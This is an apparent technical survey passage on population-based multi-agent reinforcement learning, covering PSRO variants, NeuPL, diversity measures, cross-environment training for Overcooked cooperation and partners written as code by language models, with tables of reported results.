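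In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every game. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, the average loss per game against paper. Choosing all three equally often brings the exploitability to zero, because every opponent breaks even on average.

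Self-play doesn't find this mix. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to beat its copy with paper, then switches to scissors, and then returns to rock. Each new strategy beats the last, but the agent is no harder to beat than when it started. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained a small network this way, and its strategy kept cycling. Self-play works well in games without such cycles, where the same strategy is the best response to every opponent, but it is hard to rule out cycles in a large game.

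To judge a whole population, Yao and colleagues use population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mix of its members can reach.

| Population | Least exploitable mix | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | always rock | 1 |
| Rock and paper | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 1/3 each | 0 |

### Policy-Space Response Oracles

The standard way to build such a population is Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop as follows.

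1. Play each player's policies against each of the opponent's, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a move means choosing a policy, and solve it for an equilibrium. The solution gives every policy a probability.
3. For each player, train a best response to the opponent's mix by reinforcement learning.
4. Add the best responses to the populations and repeat until neither player finds a new one.

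Suppose both players start with rock. The best response is paper. When the players can choose only rock or paper, the solution is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three strategies, the solution is the equal mix, which no strategy beats. The population exploitability falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0, but the exploitability of the current mix stays at 1 until scissors is added. In larger games, the exploitability of the current mix can rise as strategies are added.

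PSRO stops when neither player's best response earns more than that player's current mix of strategies. Each mix is then a best response to the other, so the two form an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game with exact best responses, PSRO must eventually stop, because each step adds a new deterministic strategy and there are finitely many of them.

PSRO may have to add nearly every strategy in a game before it reaches an equilibrium. McAleer and colleagues extend rock-paper-scissors to a longer cycle, where each strategy beats the one before it and loses to the one after. With seven strategies, the only equilibrium plays all seven equally often, so the population needs every one. Their own example has six strategies, and there an equal mix of three alternating strategies is already an equilibrium. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang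 and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. For any rule that chooses the opponent mix from the payoff table alone, and for every N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or takes at least N − 1 steps.

Real games have far too many strategies for this. A version of PSRO for the video game StarCraft trained nearly a thousand agents. Each step of PSRO also needs a training run, so researchers have tried to make each new policy more useful by rewarding it for differing from those already in the population.

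### Different behaviour and different payoffs

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) divides the earlier measures of diversity into two groups. Behavioural diversity concerns what a policy does, and response diversity concerns how it scores against various opponents.

Their own behavioural term compares how often the new policy and the current mix reach each combination of state and action when they play the same opponents. Computing this exactly is impractical in large games, so they train a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on situations from the current mix's games. The copy makes larger errors in unfamiliar situations, and the new policy receives a bonus equal to the error.

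Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a payoff-based measure in 2019. It averages the payoff table, weighted by the equilibrium probabilities, and counts every loss as zero, so a population scores highly if the members used often at equilibrium beat one another. The equal mix of rock, paper and scissors scores 1/3, because one pairing in three is a win, and a single strategy scores 0. They also defined the gamescape, the set of payoff rows a population can produce by mixing its members.

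Liu and colleagues turn the gamescape into a bonus. If A is the payoff table, a is the new policy's row of payoffs, and β is a set of probabilities over the existing policies, the response diversity is

minimum over β of ‖Aᵀβ − a‖².

This term is the squared distance from the new row to the nearest row that the population can already produce. Training maximises the ordinary payoff plus λ₁ times the behavioural term and λ₂ times this term. Liu and colleagues report that their populations had the lowest exploitability in two small games and the largest goal difference in a football simulator.

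Suppose both players have only rock and paper. Against those two opponents, rock earns (0, −1) and paper earns (1, 0). Scissors would earn (−1, 1), at a squared distance of 4.5 from the gamescape. A policy that forfeits every game would earn (−1, −1), at a squared distance of 1, so the measure rewards it too. Deliberate losing is a problem here much as sabotage is in cooperative games. Yao and colleagues raise this objection and suspect it explains why Liu and colleagues switch on the payoff term only later in training.

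### Policy Space Diversity

Yao and colleagues also prove that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability. In their counterexample, based on rock-paper-scissors, player 1 can also play a strong version of each move, which additionally beats the ordinary move of its own type. Strong scissors beats paper and scissors but loses to rock. Player 1's population already contains ordinary scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and the opponent's contains rock, paper and an even mix of the two.

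| Policy added for player 1 | Payoffs against the opponent's three policies | Does the gamescape grow? | Payoff player 1 can guarantee against any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.20 |
| Strong scissors | −1, 1, 0 | no | 0.33 |
| Half ordinary rock, half strong rock | 0.5, −1, −0.25 | yes | 0.20 |

Strong scissors gets the same payoffs as ordinary scissors against this population because no member plays scissors. The payoff measure therefore assigns no value to adding strong scissors, although it would be a useful addition. The measure does assign value to the rock mixture, which is not useful because strong rock always does at least as well.

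The alternative proposed by Yao and colleagues measures policies without reference to the opponent's population. The policy hull is the set of all strategies that a population can produce by mixing its members. If one population's hull contains another's, its population exploitability is no higher, and the population exploitability is zero exactly when the hulls contain an equilibrium. The diversity of a new policy π is its distance from the hull:

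minimum over mixes m in the hull of the average of KL(π(s) ‖ m(s)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions in state s. The average is taken over the states π meets when it plays against a chosen opponent b. Policy Space Diversity PSRO (PSD-PSRO) maximises the payoff against the opponent's current mix plus λ times this distance.

By Theorem 4.2, while the population exploitability is above zero, adding an optimal solution of this objective strictly enlarges the hull and hence reduces the exploitability. The theorem also gives that once an optimal solution no longer enlarges the hull, the population contains an equilibrium of the full game.

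1. If the populations contain no equilibrium, at least one player's best response lies outside that player's hull.
2. Every policy inside the hull is at distance zero, so its objective is just its payoff, which cannot exceed the best response's payoff.
3. The best response earns its payoff plus a positive bonus, so no policy inside the hull can be optimal.

The "hence" in the first part is too strong. Yao and colleagues' proposition shows only that exploitability can't rise when the hull grows. The rock mixture in the table lies outside player 1's hull, yet adding it leaves the guaranteed payoff at 0.20. The second part is sound but doesn't show that the process ends. Ordinary PSRO adds deterministic strategies, and a finite game has only finitely many of them, but the diversity bonus can favour randomised strategies, of which there are infinitely many.

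The theorem also assumes exact optimisation and an opponent b that takes every action with nonzero probability. In the experiments, b is the opponent's current mix, which may never take some actions. Yao and colleagues also estimate the distance to the hull by sampling mixes from it and taking the smallest distance, which can overestimate the true distance but never underestimate it. A policy that adds nothing to the hull may therefore still earn a bonus.

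They tested the effect of λ in a game on a plane with seven humps, where good play spreads over all of them, and in Leduc poker, a simplified poker with six cards. Setting λ = 0 gives plain PSRO. The table gives the exploitability of the final population's equilibrium mix.

| λ | Seven humps | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.419 | 0.590 |
| 0.1 | – | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | – | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.398 |
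| 2 | 0.025 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.664 |
| 50 | 0.077 | – |

The distance bonus cut exploitability by 94% in the first game and 40% in the second at the best setting. Too much diversity made the Leduc player worse than plain PSRO. In Goofspiel, a bidding card game, PSD-PSRO won 58% of games against PSRO, 63% against a version that trains several best responses in parallel, and 64% against Balduzzi and colleagues' method. Yao and colleagues didn't include Liu and colleagues' method in the poker and Goofspiel tests because it was hard to tune and its code wasn't available. Their experiments therefore don't compare the two measures in larger games.

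In Leduc poker, calculating the distance took 8% of the running time, training best responses took 60%, and filling in the payoff table took 31%. A diversity term therefore saves a lot of compute only if it reduces the number of steps.

### Neural Population Learning

PSRO usually trains each best response from scratch, so every new policy must relearn basic skills such as moving around, against opponents that keep getting better. It also has to cut off each run, and a policy that has stopped improving may be stuck short of a best response. Neural Population Learning (NeuPL) addresses both problems by putting the whole population in one network, an approach that ScaPT and others later used for cooperative partners.

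The network receives the usual observations and a list of probabilities σᵢ, which describes the mix of opponents that policy i must learn to beat. Given σᵢ, the network plays as policy i.

1. Fix the first policy, which can be any simple strategy.
2. Let each later policy train only against the policies before it, in the proportions given by its list.
3. Train all the policies together, and use part of the games (30% in the experiments) to teach another network to predict the payoff between any two of them.
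4. Periodically solve the predicted payoff table for equilibria, as PSRO does, and update the lists.

Two policies with the same list are the same policy, so the population starts with fewer distinct policies. A new one appears when the latest policy enters the equilibrium mix. Earlier policies can keep improving, so there is no need to decide when each best response is finished.

NeuPL's convergence proof assumes that training finds an exact and unique best response in finite time, that the first policy stays fixed, and that a deterministic rule computes each policy's list of opponents from the payoffs among earlier policies. The second policy then settles because its only opponent is fixed, the third settles because the first two have, and so on. If the rule picks an equilibrium and there are enough policies, the population reaches an equilibrium of the full game.

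*Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. Training determines what a policy does only in the situations it meets. In the paper's example, player 1 announces left, middle or right, and player 2 earns a point for choosing something else. If player 1 always announces left, player 2 learns to avoid left but doesn't learn how to respond to the other two announcements. A later player 1 may announce middle, and player 2's reply to that announcement can change whenever the shared network learns something else. Later policies would then be training against an opponent whose behavior keeps changing. The proof therefore also requires that every state can occur at each step of training.

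The 2024 paper removes this condition by training one step of best responses at a time. A frozen copy of the network provides the opponents, and an extra loss trains the older policies to match the copy's behaviour while the network learns the new ones. The method gives up NeuPL's simultaneous training, and its new guarantee assumes that the network matches the frozen copy perfectly.

Liu, Marris and colleagues tested NeuPL in running-with-scissors, where two players collect hidden stocks of rock, paper and scissors and then compare them. They measured populations by relative performance, the payoff when each side plays its best mix against the other's population. Eight NeuPL policies beat PSRO populations of eight, even when PSRO had twice as many training updates. Sharing skills seems to explain much of this advantage. Agents that inherited layers from the trained network learned to beat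 a mix of NeuPL's first four policies, or of its first seven, but a new agent with random initial weights did not. Raising the maximum population size above eight made little difference to the results, and the number of distinct policies levelled off at about twelve.

The 2024 paper describes the compute needed to train a NeuPL population as "comparable to that of self-play". The experiments show that larger populations don't need more hardware. In running-with-scissors, runs at every maximum population size used 128 game-playing processes and one training chip, and all converged within two days. However, the team didn't compare NeuPL's training time with that of plain self-play, and performance relative to PSRO doesn't measure exploitability. The 2024 paper acknowledges that NeuPL had not been shown to converge in games small enough to check.

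*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extends the network so that it also learns best responses to any mix of its basic policies. A player who can roughly estimate the odds of facing each opposing style can then enter those odds without further training.

### Different attitudes to risk

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, vary each agent's attitude to risk, without using a payoff table or a diversity term. An ordinary agent values a situation by averaging over what might happen next. Their agents weight outcomes better than expected by τ and outcomes worse than expected by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 this is ordinary training. As τ approaches 1, the agent values a situation by its best case, and as τ approaches 0, by its worst.

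Suppose a move wins (+1) or loses (−1) with equal probability. The move's value is the point where the weighted surprises balance, which is 2τ − 1. An agent with τ = 0.9 values the move at 0.8 and prefers it to a guaranteed draw, while an agent with τ = 0.1 values it at −0.8 and takes the draw.

The population has five agents, with starting values of τ from 0.1 to 0.9. They play opponents drawn at random from all current agents and their past copies. An agent whose rating falls too low copies the weights and τ of a better one, then shifts τ by a random amount of up to 0.2. In a sumo game between two simulated ants, an agent with τ = 0.7 kept attacking, while one with τ = 0.3 spread its legs and held its ground.

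Jiang and colleagues trained each method three times, kept the highest-rated run and played 200 games per pairing. Their agent beat plain self-play in 64% of games at simple volleyball and 67% at sumo. It beat Maximum Entropy training, one of the cooperative methods above, in 64% of volleyball games and 58% of sumo games. Against PSRO it won 53% of games at both, a margin that could be due to chance over 200 games, but a run took about 12 hours, compared with 34 for PSRO.

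Matching PSRO in a third of the time is a good result for a method that changes only a few lines of the learning algorithm. But the method doesn't guarantee that its agents differ, because two values of τ may produce the same play, and copying the better agents makes the population more alike. A win rate against a few rivals also doesn't measure exploitability. In a game with cycles, an agent can beat every rival in the test and still lose badly to an opponent that nobody trained.

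### Testing each addition directly

Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each candidate addition would reduce population exploitability, rather than measuring how different it is. In each round of Global PSRO, one network learns candidate responses to several opponent mixes, one from the usual rule and the rest drawn at random. Another network then learns to exploit the population as it would be with each candidate added. The method adds the candidate that leaves the population least exploitable, together with the exploiter trained against that population.

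The table compares the methods in 13-card Goofspiel. It shows estimated population exploitability after 153.6 million steps, for four ways of choosing the opponent mix. Every method had the same budget, and Global PSRO's included all the games it used to choose candidates.

| Opponent mix | Plain PSRO | PSD-PSRO | NeuPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the payoff table | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.142 |
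| AlphaRank (an evolutionary ranking) | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.334 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 | 0.170 |

Global PSRO reached 0.046. The diversity bonus lowered exploitability in three of four rows by the end, but after the first 19.2 million steps it was worse than plain PSRO in all four. NeuPL was better than plain PSRO in every row at both points, so sharing a network was the more dependable improvement. Global PSRO's advantage seems to come from how it chooses candidates, since picking one at random from the same pool caused one of the largest losses in the team's tests on smaller games.

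Other recent work reduces the computation needed for each step. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that filling in the payoff table takes the most computation. With four players and 1,000 games per combination of policies, adding each player's tenth policy takes about 3.4 million games, while training a best response takes roughly 10,000. In Yao and colleagues' timings, filling in the table takes a smaller share of the time for two players, where the number of combinations grows much more slowly.

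Their method keeps a window of about 30 policies. It builds a rough table of results from the best response's training games and uses it to discard a weak policy whenever it adds a new one. PSRO took 2.6 times as long in Leduc poker, 1.8 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.2 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The window method played better in all three. Adding Yao and colleagues' diversity term helped in Leduc poker but not in Goofspiel. The drawback is that the final mix of policies also has to be computed from the rough table.

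*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) needs fewer games because it trains all the players' best responses on the same recorded play. A learner trained only on play from the current mix of strategies can misjudge moves that nobody tried, so the method adds a small share δ of exploratory play. If each best response is within ε of optimal against that play, the final mix is within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium, where payoffs lie between −R and R. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and 5% exploration, the exploration adds at most 0.1 to the error.

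## Varying the environment as well as the partner

The cooperative methods above all keep the game fixed and vary the partner, so a cooperator trained for one kitchen must be retrained when the kitchen changes. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the environment instead. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains a single agent in self-play, with no partner population, and generates a new environment for each episode. The agent maximises the average of J(c, c) over many environments, whereas the two-stage recipe maximises the average of J(c, πₖ) over many partners in one environment. McKee and colleagues had already found that training on more levels helps agents cooperate on new levels, but they did not test their agents with people.

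### Why a convention tied to one layout does not carry over

Jha and colleagues first used a small game called Dual Destination. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of an open five-by-five grid with two green squares. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the pair earns 3 points for every step on which they occupy different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so "red goes up, blue goes down" is as good as the reverse. Each self-play run settles on one of these conventions, so a red agent from one run may head for the same square as a blue agent from another.

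If the goal squares and starting positions change every episode, a fixed rule like "red goes up" usually fails, so the agent has to attend to where the goals are. A random layout also tends to make one assignment of agents to goals faster than the other. Suppose red is two steps from goal A and five from goal B, while blue is four steps from A and three from B. Sending red to A and blue to B takes three steps, and the other assignment takes five. Agents that learn to play well will choose the first, so agents from separate runs will make the same choice without having trained together.

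In the fixed version, agents need three steps to reach the squares, so they can earn at most 0.955 of the maximum score. Agents trained on generated layouts scored 0.931 in cross-play on the fixed layout, which they had never trained on, and 0.966 on generated layouts. Fictitious Co-Play did better than plain self-play on the fixed layout but failed on 100 new ones. Training on generated layouts took no more compute than plain self-play, but the agents needed a network with memory. A version without memory never earned a positive score.

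### Generated kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

1. Pick the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and remove everything else.
2. Place a plate pile, an onion pile, a pot and a delivery point on walls the chefs can reach, then add a second set on any free walls.
3. Place the chefs at random. If a counter divides the kitchen, put one on each side.
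4. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time.
5. Discard the result if its objects are arranged as in one of the standard kitchens, which are reserved for testing.

Every method trained for 3 billion steps with six seeds. In cross-play in the five standard kitchens, the agent trained on generated kitchens averaged 130.5 points and beat self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, even though those three had trained in the test kitchens. In 100 new generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero every time. Another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen raised the agent's cross-play score there but lowered it in the generated kitchens.

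A high cross-play score can mean only that every run of a method learned the same habit, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents from different methods and treated the choice of method as a game. In this game, players who gradually switched to better-scoring methods moved towards Cross-Environment Cooperation or its fine-tuned version.

They then recruited 80 people online, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, to play 200-step games. The agent scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, but lower than E3T. People still rated it the most adaptable, least frustrating and most enjoyable partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person's inefficient plan will score lower than one that follows its own. The agent's lack of practice in the two kitchens may explain its lower score just as much.

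Kang and colleagues reran the method with ten seeds, and their scores support the second explanation.

| Kitchen | Generated kitchens, self-play | Generated kitchens, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 82 | 52 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 203 | 175 | 166 |
| Cramped Room | 221 | 219 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 112 | 81 | 140 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 283 | 251 | 479 |

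The agent trained on generated kitchens scores an average of 25 points lower in cross-play than in self-play, compared with 126 points lower for agents trained by self-play in each kitchen. But it averaged only 180 points in self-play, in kitchens it had never seen, while the agents trained in each kitchen averaged 280. Jha and colleagues report that its scores were still rising after 3 billion steps, so longer training might narrow the difference in self-play scores.

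The rerun also reverses one of the original results, with Fictitious Co-Play now winning in four of the five kitchens. The two teams trained it for very different numbers of steps (3 billion and 30 million), and neither study shows which setting is fairer.

### Conventions that work in every layout

Changing the layout removes only conventions that depend on the layout. Every game of Hanabi starts from a random deal, yet separate self-play runs still settle on incompatible codes for hints, because a code can be used equally well with any deal. Similarly, two chefs in Overcooked can follow a convention of always walking clockwise around a central counter in any kitchen that has one, even if the kitchen is rotated.

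One of Jha and colleagues' own experiments supports the same conclusion. They added two pink squares to Dual Destination and rewarded the pair for occupying either both green squares or both pink ones. The choice of colour doesn't depend on the layout, and a pair that always chooses green can succeed in every layout.

| Dual Destination with two colours | Generated layouts | Fictitious Co-Play | Self-play |
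|---|---|---|---|
| The layout the other two methods trained on | 0.404 | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| New layouts | 0.446 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The method still scored highest, but less than half as much as it had with one colour. Disagreement over colours would cause a drop of about this size, though the agents may also have learned the harder game less well.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found clearer evidence in a foraging task. Two agents share a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. Training varied the goals' positions. The single self-play agent did well with new positions, but its score dropped when it met a partner from another run. With both new partners and new positions, it earned about half as much as the team's method, which adds a partner population. If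 some runs learn "go to the upper goal" and others learn "go to the lower goal", each run's agent plays perfectly with a copy of itself wherever the goals are, but many pairs from different runs fail.

The team also looked for conventions in Overcooked agents trained on generated kitchens. In Coordination Ring, when a chef stood in the bottom left corner holding an onion, some of the eight agents preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise loop, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

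Across the five kitchens, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' action probabilities was 0.299, compared with 0.309 for seeds trained by self-play in each kitchen and 0.429 for CoMeDi's partners. Agents trained in varied environments were therefore about as different from one another as ordinary seeds are. These figures have the weakness of all action-based measures, and some of the disagreement may come from hesitation, since the agents had not trained in the five test kitchens.

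The same comparison includes the divergence between the two most similar partners in each population. For Maximum Entropy training in Forced Coordination, this divergence was 0.005, so two of the eight partners were nearly identical despite the diversity bonus.

The first study's claim is therefore too broad. Varying the environment can replace varying the partner where the layout determines the sensible division of work. It also teaches an agent to cope with unfamiliar situations, which was much of the problem in Overcooked, as earlier sections showed. But it does nothing to make separate runs agree on a choice that every layout leaves open.

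### Why the first attempt to combine them failed

Jha and colleagues added partner variety to training on generated kitchens by using E3T's noisy partner, which acted at random half the time. The cross-play score fell from 130.5 to 28.2 in the standard kitchens. In the 100 new kitchens, the combination scored 58.1, compared with 41.7 for the fine-tuned agent. Its training reward was half that of the version without noise. They conclude that combining random partners with changing kitchens makes learning so noisy that it would need a larger network and longer training.

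The choice of partner probably also contributed. A noisy copy makes soup harder to cook while the agent is still learning what each kitchen requires, and it brings no new conventions, so partner variety made training harder with little benefit to the agent.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used a curriculum to vary both the environment and the partner. The method generated 6,000 small kitchens and regularly added frozen copies of the agent to a population of partners. For each copy, it kept a list of the 1,000 kitchens in which that copy and the agent had scored lowest, and training favoured the copy whose list contained the lowest-scoring kitchen. When paired with a human proxy, the resulting agent beat an agent trained by self-play on randomly chosen kitchens in all five test layouts. When paired with 20 people, it beat the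 baselines in four of the five.

Choosing kitchens by low score worked better than choosing them by regret, the opposite of what one would expect from methods that search for a cooperator's weaknesses. But regret was only roughly estimated from the agent's own prediction errors, which may explain the result. You et al. also acknowledge that past copies of one agent don't provide different strategies.

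### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Zhang and colleagues' method uses partners that are both competent and separately trained.

1. Train partners independently by self-play on generated kitchens, as Jha and colleagues did.
2. Freeze six of them and keep an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each, which gives 18 partners.
3. Train a cooperator with memory, drawing both a partner and a kitchen at random for each episode.

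The cooperator also has to predict the next state of the game. Its memory network summarises everything it has observed as a vector z. A second network receives z and the cooperator's own action a, and predicts the next state s′. Training maximises

average return − λ × average of [−ln p(s′ | z, a)].

The rules are the same in every kitchen and the cooperator knows its own action, so the main unknown is what the partner will do. If the partner is about to drop an onion in the pot, a correct prediction must show one more onion there. The vector z must therefore carry information about the partner, which the cooperator's policy can also use.

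The cooperator had the best average cross-play score over the five standard kitchens, although it had not trained in them and the single-kitchen methods had. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and the cooperator also outscored the single self-play agent. The cooperator also did best when paired with human proxies.

Zhang and colleagues then tested six agents with 73 people, each of whom played one 200-step game with every agent in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The new cooperator scored significantly higher than all five rivals: Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy training, CoMeDi, the single self-play agent and PACE, which rewards a cooperator for identifying its partner. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. They did not test E3T, the only method that had outscored the single self-play agent when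 paired with people in the earlier study.

### What the prediction task changed

Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores throughout training, which is good evidence that the task helps. It doesn't show that the earlier combination failed for lack of prediction, because Zhang and colleagues also replaced the noisy copy with frozen, consistent partners, and either change could have been enough. The test without prediction also left out the single self-play agent, so it is unclear how much a population alone would have gained.

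The cooperator's internal state, z, tracks its partner. The cooperator's predictions implied the partner's next movement with accuracy well above chance, for both human and AI partners. A simple classifier could tell from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and its accuracy rose during the episode. The same kind of classifier extracted nothing useful from the single self-play agent, but the comparison is uneven because that agent never trained with beginners and so had no need to learn to distinguish them.

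The cooperator also acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring example, the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer right-hand pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the cooperator drops its onion in the nearer pot and relies on the partner to fetch the next. With a beginner, it more often uses the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. In all five standard kitchens, its actions depended on the partner's training stage more than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues note that z captures a partner's general skill better than its particular intentions, so it may help less with a skilled stranger who follows a different convention.

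An explicit prediction task may not always be necessary. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) uses Overcooked experiments to argue that agents with memory learn to model their partners when the best policy depends on what the partner is like.

### What it costs

The method needs far more game steps than the others, and it is practical only because Overcooked can run on a graphics processor. Jha and colleagues report speeds of up to 10 million steps a minute, and at that speed 3 billion steps would take five hours. But Zhang and colleagues, simulating 4,096 kitchens in parallel, ran about 30,000 steps a second, or about 28 hours for one agent, and Kang and colleagues' rerun took 44 hours.

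Training in varied kitchens takes the same time however many kitchens the agent will work in. In Kang and colleagues' timings, Fictitious Co-Play took 3 hours 12 minutes per kitchen, so a single 44-hour run takes less time if the agent will work in about 14 or more kitchens. Cross-Environment Co-Play needs seven such runs, six for partners and one for the cooperator. At Zhang and colleagues' speed, that is about 195 processor-hours, roughly what Fictitious Co-Play would need for 60 kitchens, though the two groups used different hardware. The partners can train in parallel, which cuts the wait to about two days.

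Each 3-billion-step run would take 35 days in a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second. The designer also needs a way to generate varied environments that are all solvable. Kang and colleagues left Cross-Environment Cooperation out of their four-goal game because it requires modifying the environment. Jha and colleagues point out that an earlier generator for Overcooked could produce unsolvable kitchens, and that agents trained on its kitchens coordinated poorly with new partners in unseen kitchens.

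## Partners and policies written as code by language models

The methods described so far all train partners with reinforcement learning, which accounts for most of their computation. A large language model can write a partner as a short program in seconds, and the program takes little computation to run. Teiletche and colleagues build a partner population this way. Chirra and colleagues have a language model write the cooperator directly, without a partner population.

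### From a description to a program

Teiletche and colleagues measure variety on written descriptions of how a partner plays instead of on its movements. Their method, PopGen, works as follows.

1. Give a language model a description of the game and ask for twice as many behaviours as needed. The model also states how probable it considers each one, a trick that brings out less obvious answers.
2. Ask it to merge the candidates into the best set of the required size. One Overcooked behaviour, for example, is an "onion-to-pot master".
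3. Have a model write each behaviour as a Python function that turns observations into actions.
4. Play the program with a fixed scripted partner from several starting states. A model that can read images looks at each game and decides whether the play matches the description.
5. If too few games match, a second model (the advisor) reads the judge's reasons and suggests changes. The loop allows five attempts and keeps the best program.

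To measure how varied a set of K behaviours is, the team converts each description into an embedding, a vector of length 1 that represents the meaning of the text. If e₁ to e_K are the embeddings, the diversity is

D = average over all pairs k < l of √(2 × (1 − eₖ · eₗ)).

Each term is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, since ‖eₖ − eₗ‖² = 2 − 2(eₖ · eₗ). It is 0 when the embeddings are identical and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

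The simplest way to raise D is to ask for stranger behaviours, many of which no sensible player would adopt. Teiletche and colleagues therefore also had a model grade each description for realism, relevance to the game and specificity, out of 15 in total. Sets of 30 behaviours generated independently had the highest quality (14.45) but little variety (0.446). PopGen's sets had more variety (0.728) but lower quality (12.74). Grading for realism also provides some protection against sabotage, because a description such as "blocks the plate dispenser all game" should get a low grade.

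D measures differences between texts, which may not reflect differences in play. "Always go to the north landmark" and "always go to the south landmark" differ by one word, so their embeddings are probably close, yet the two partners are incompatible. Two differently worded descriptions of an onion specialist may be further apart. The procedure does not guarantee that two descriptions lead to different play, or that a list covers the conventions people use. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) addresses the second problem by first studying how human teams differ, for example in how they share the workload, and then searching for prompts that make language-model agents vary in the same ways.

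### Programs compared with reward functions

Whether a program does what its description says is a separate question. The team's adherence score for a policy π and a behaviour b is the share of M games that the judge accepts:

Adh(π, b) = (1/M) × [V(τ₁, b) + … + V(τ_M, b)],

where V is 1 if game τ matches the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Average adherence rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% on the best of five. On ten new starting states, the same programs went from 57% to 66%, so part of the improvement was specific to the starting states used for feedback.

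SemDiv, an earlier method from Li, Yuan and colleagues' *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), also begins with descriptions. A language model turns each description into a reward function, and SemDiv uses it to train a teammate by reinforcement learning. It keeps the teammate only if its behaviour is meaningful, new and true to the description. The language model proposes behaviours one at a time, with the earlier ones as input. In Teiletche and colleagues' comparison, PopGen's descriptions were 30% more diverse than those generated this way, but their quality was 6% lower.

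Teiletche and colleagues then gave both ways of building partners the same descriptions. The table shows adherence on new starting states.

| Game | Program | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Collecting food that can need two agents | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Predator and prey | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Overcooked, large kitchen | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.43 |

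Reward functions specify behaviour indirectly, since an agent can collect the reward without playing as intended. Cooperators trained with the programs scored higher with unfamiliar partners in all four games. This experiment tests only SemDiv's reward functions, without its check that rejects unfaithful teammates.

Writing a program took 8.1 seconds on average, while training a policy on a generated reward took 2,879 seconds (48 minutes). The 8.1 seconds exclude the test games, which take about 10 seconds each, and the judge's and advisor's work. Even so, producing four partners this way should take minutes instead of hours. The team reports no prices for the language-model calls.

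### Results with scripted partners

Teiletche and colleagues trained a cooperator with four PopGen partners, favouring the difficult ones as Maximum Entropy training does. The baselines were populations from different random seeds, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy training and CoMeDi. They then tested each cooperator with four scripted partners per game, which they had specified without a language model. The table compares PopGen with the best baseline on each measure. The worst-partner score is each run's lowest score with any test partner, averaged over five runs.

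| Game | PopGen, average | Best baseline, average | PopGen, worst partner | Best baseline, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four landmarks | 1.70 | 1.56 (CoMeDi) | 1.41 | 1.40 (CoMeDi) |
| Collecting food | 0.87 | 0.81 (different seeds) | 0.76 | 0.73 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Predator and prey | 1.59 | 1.30 (Maximum Entropy) | 1.33 | 1.07 (Fictitious Co-Play) |
| Overcooked | 120.9 | 86.3 (CoMeDi) | 31.2 | 11.2 (CoMeDi) |

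PopGen came first on every measure, but its lead over CoMeDi in the landmark game and Overcooked is well within the variation between runs. The worst-partner score in Overcooked has a standard deviation of 44.6, larger than its mean, so some runs must have scored close to zero.

The Overcooked average also depends heavily on one partner.

| Overcooked test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
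| Loads the pot only | 36 | 11 |
| Loads the pot and starts it | 341 | 81 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
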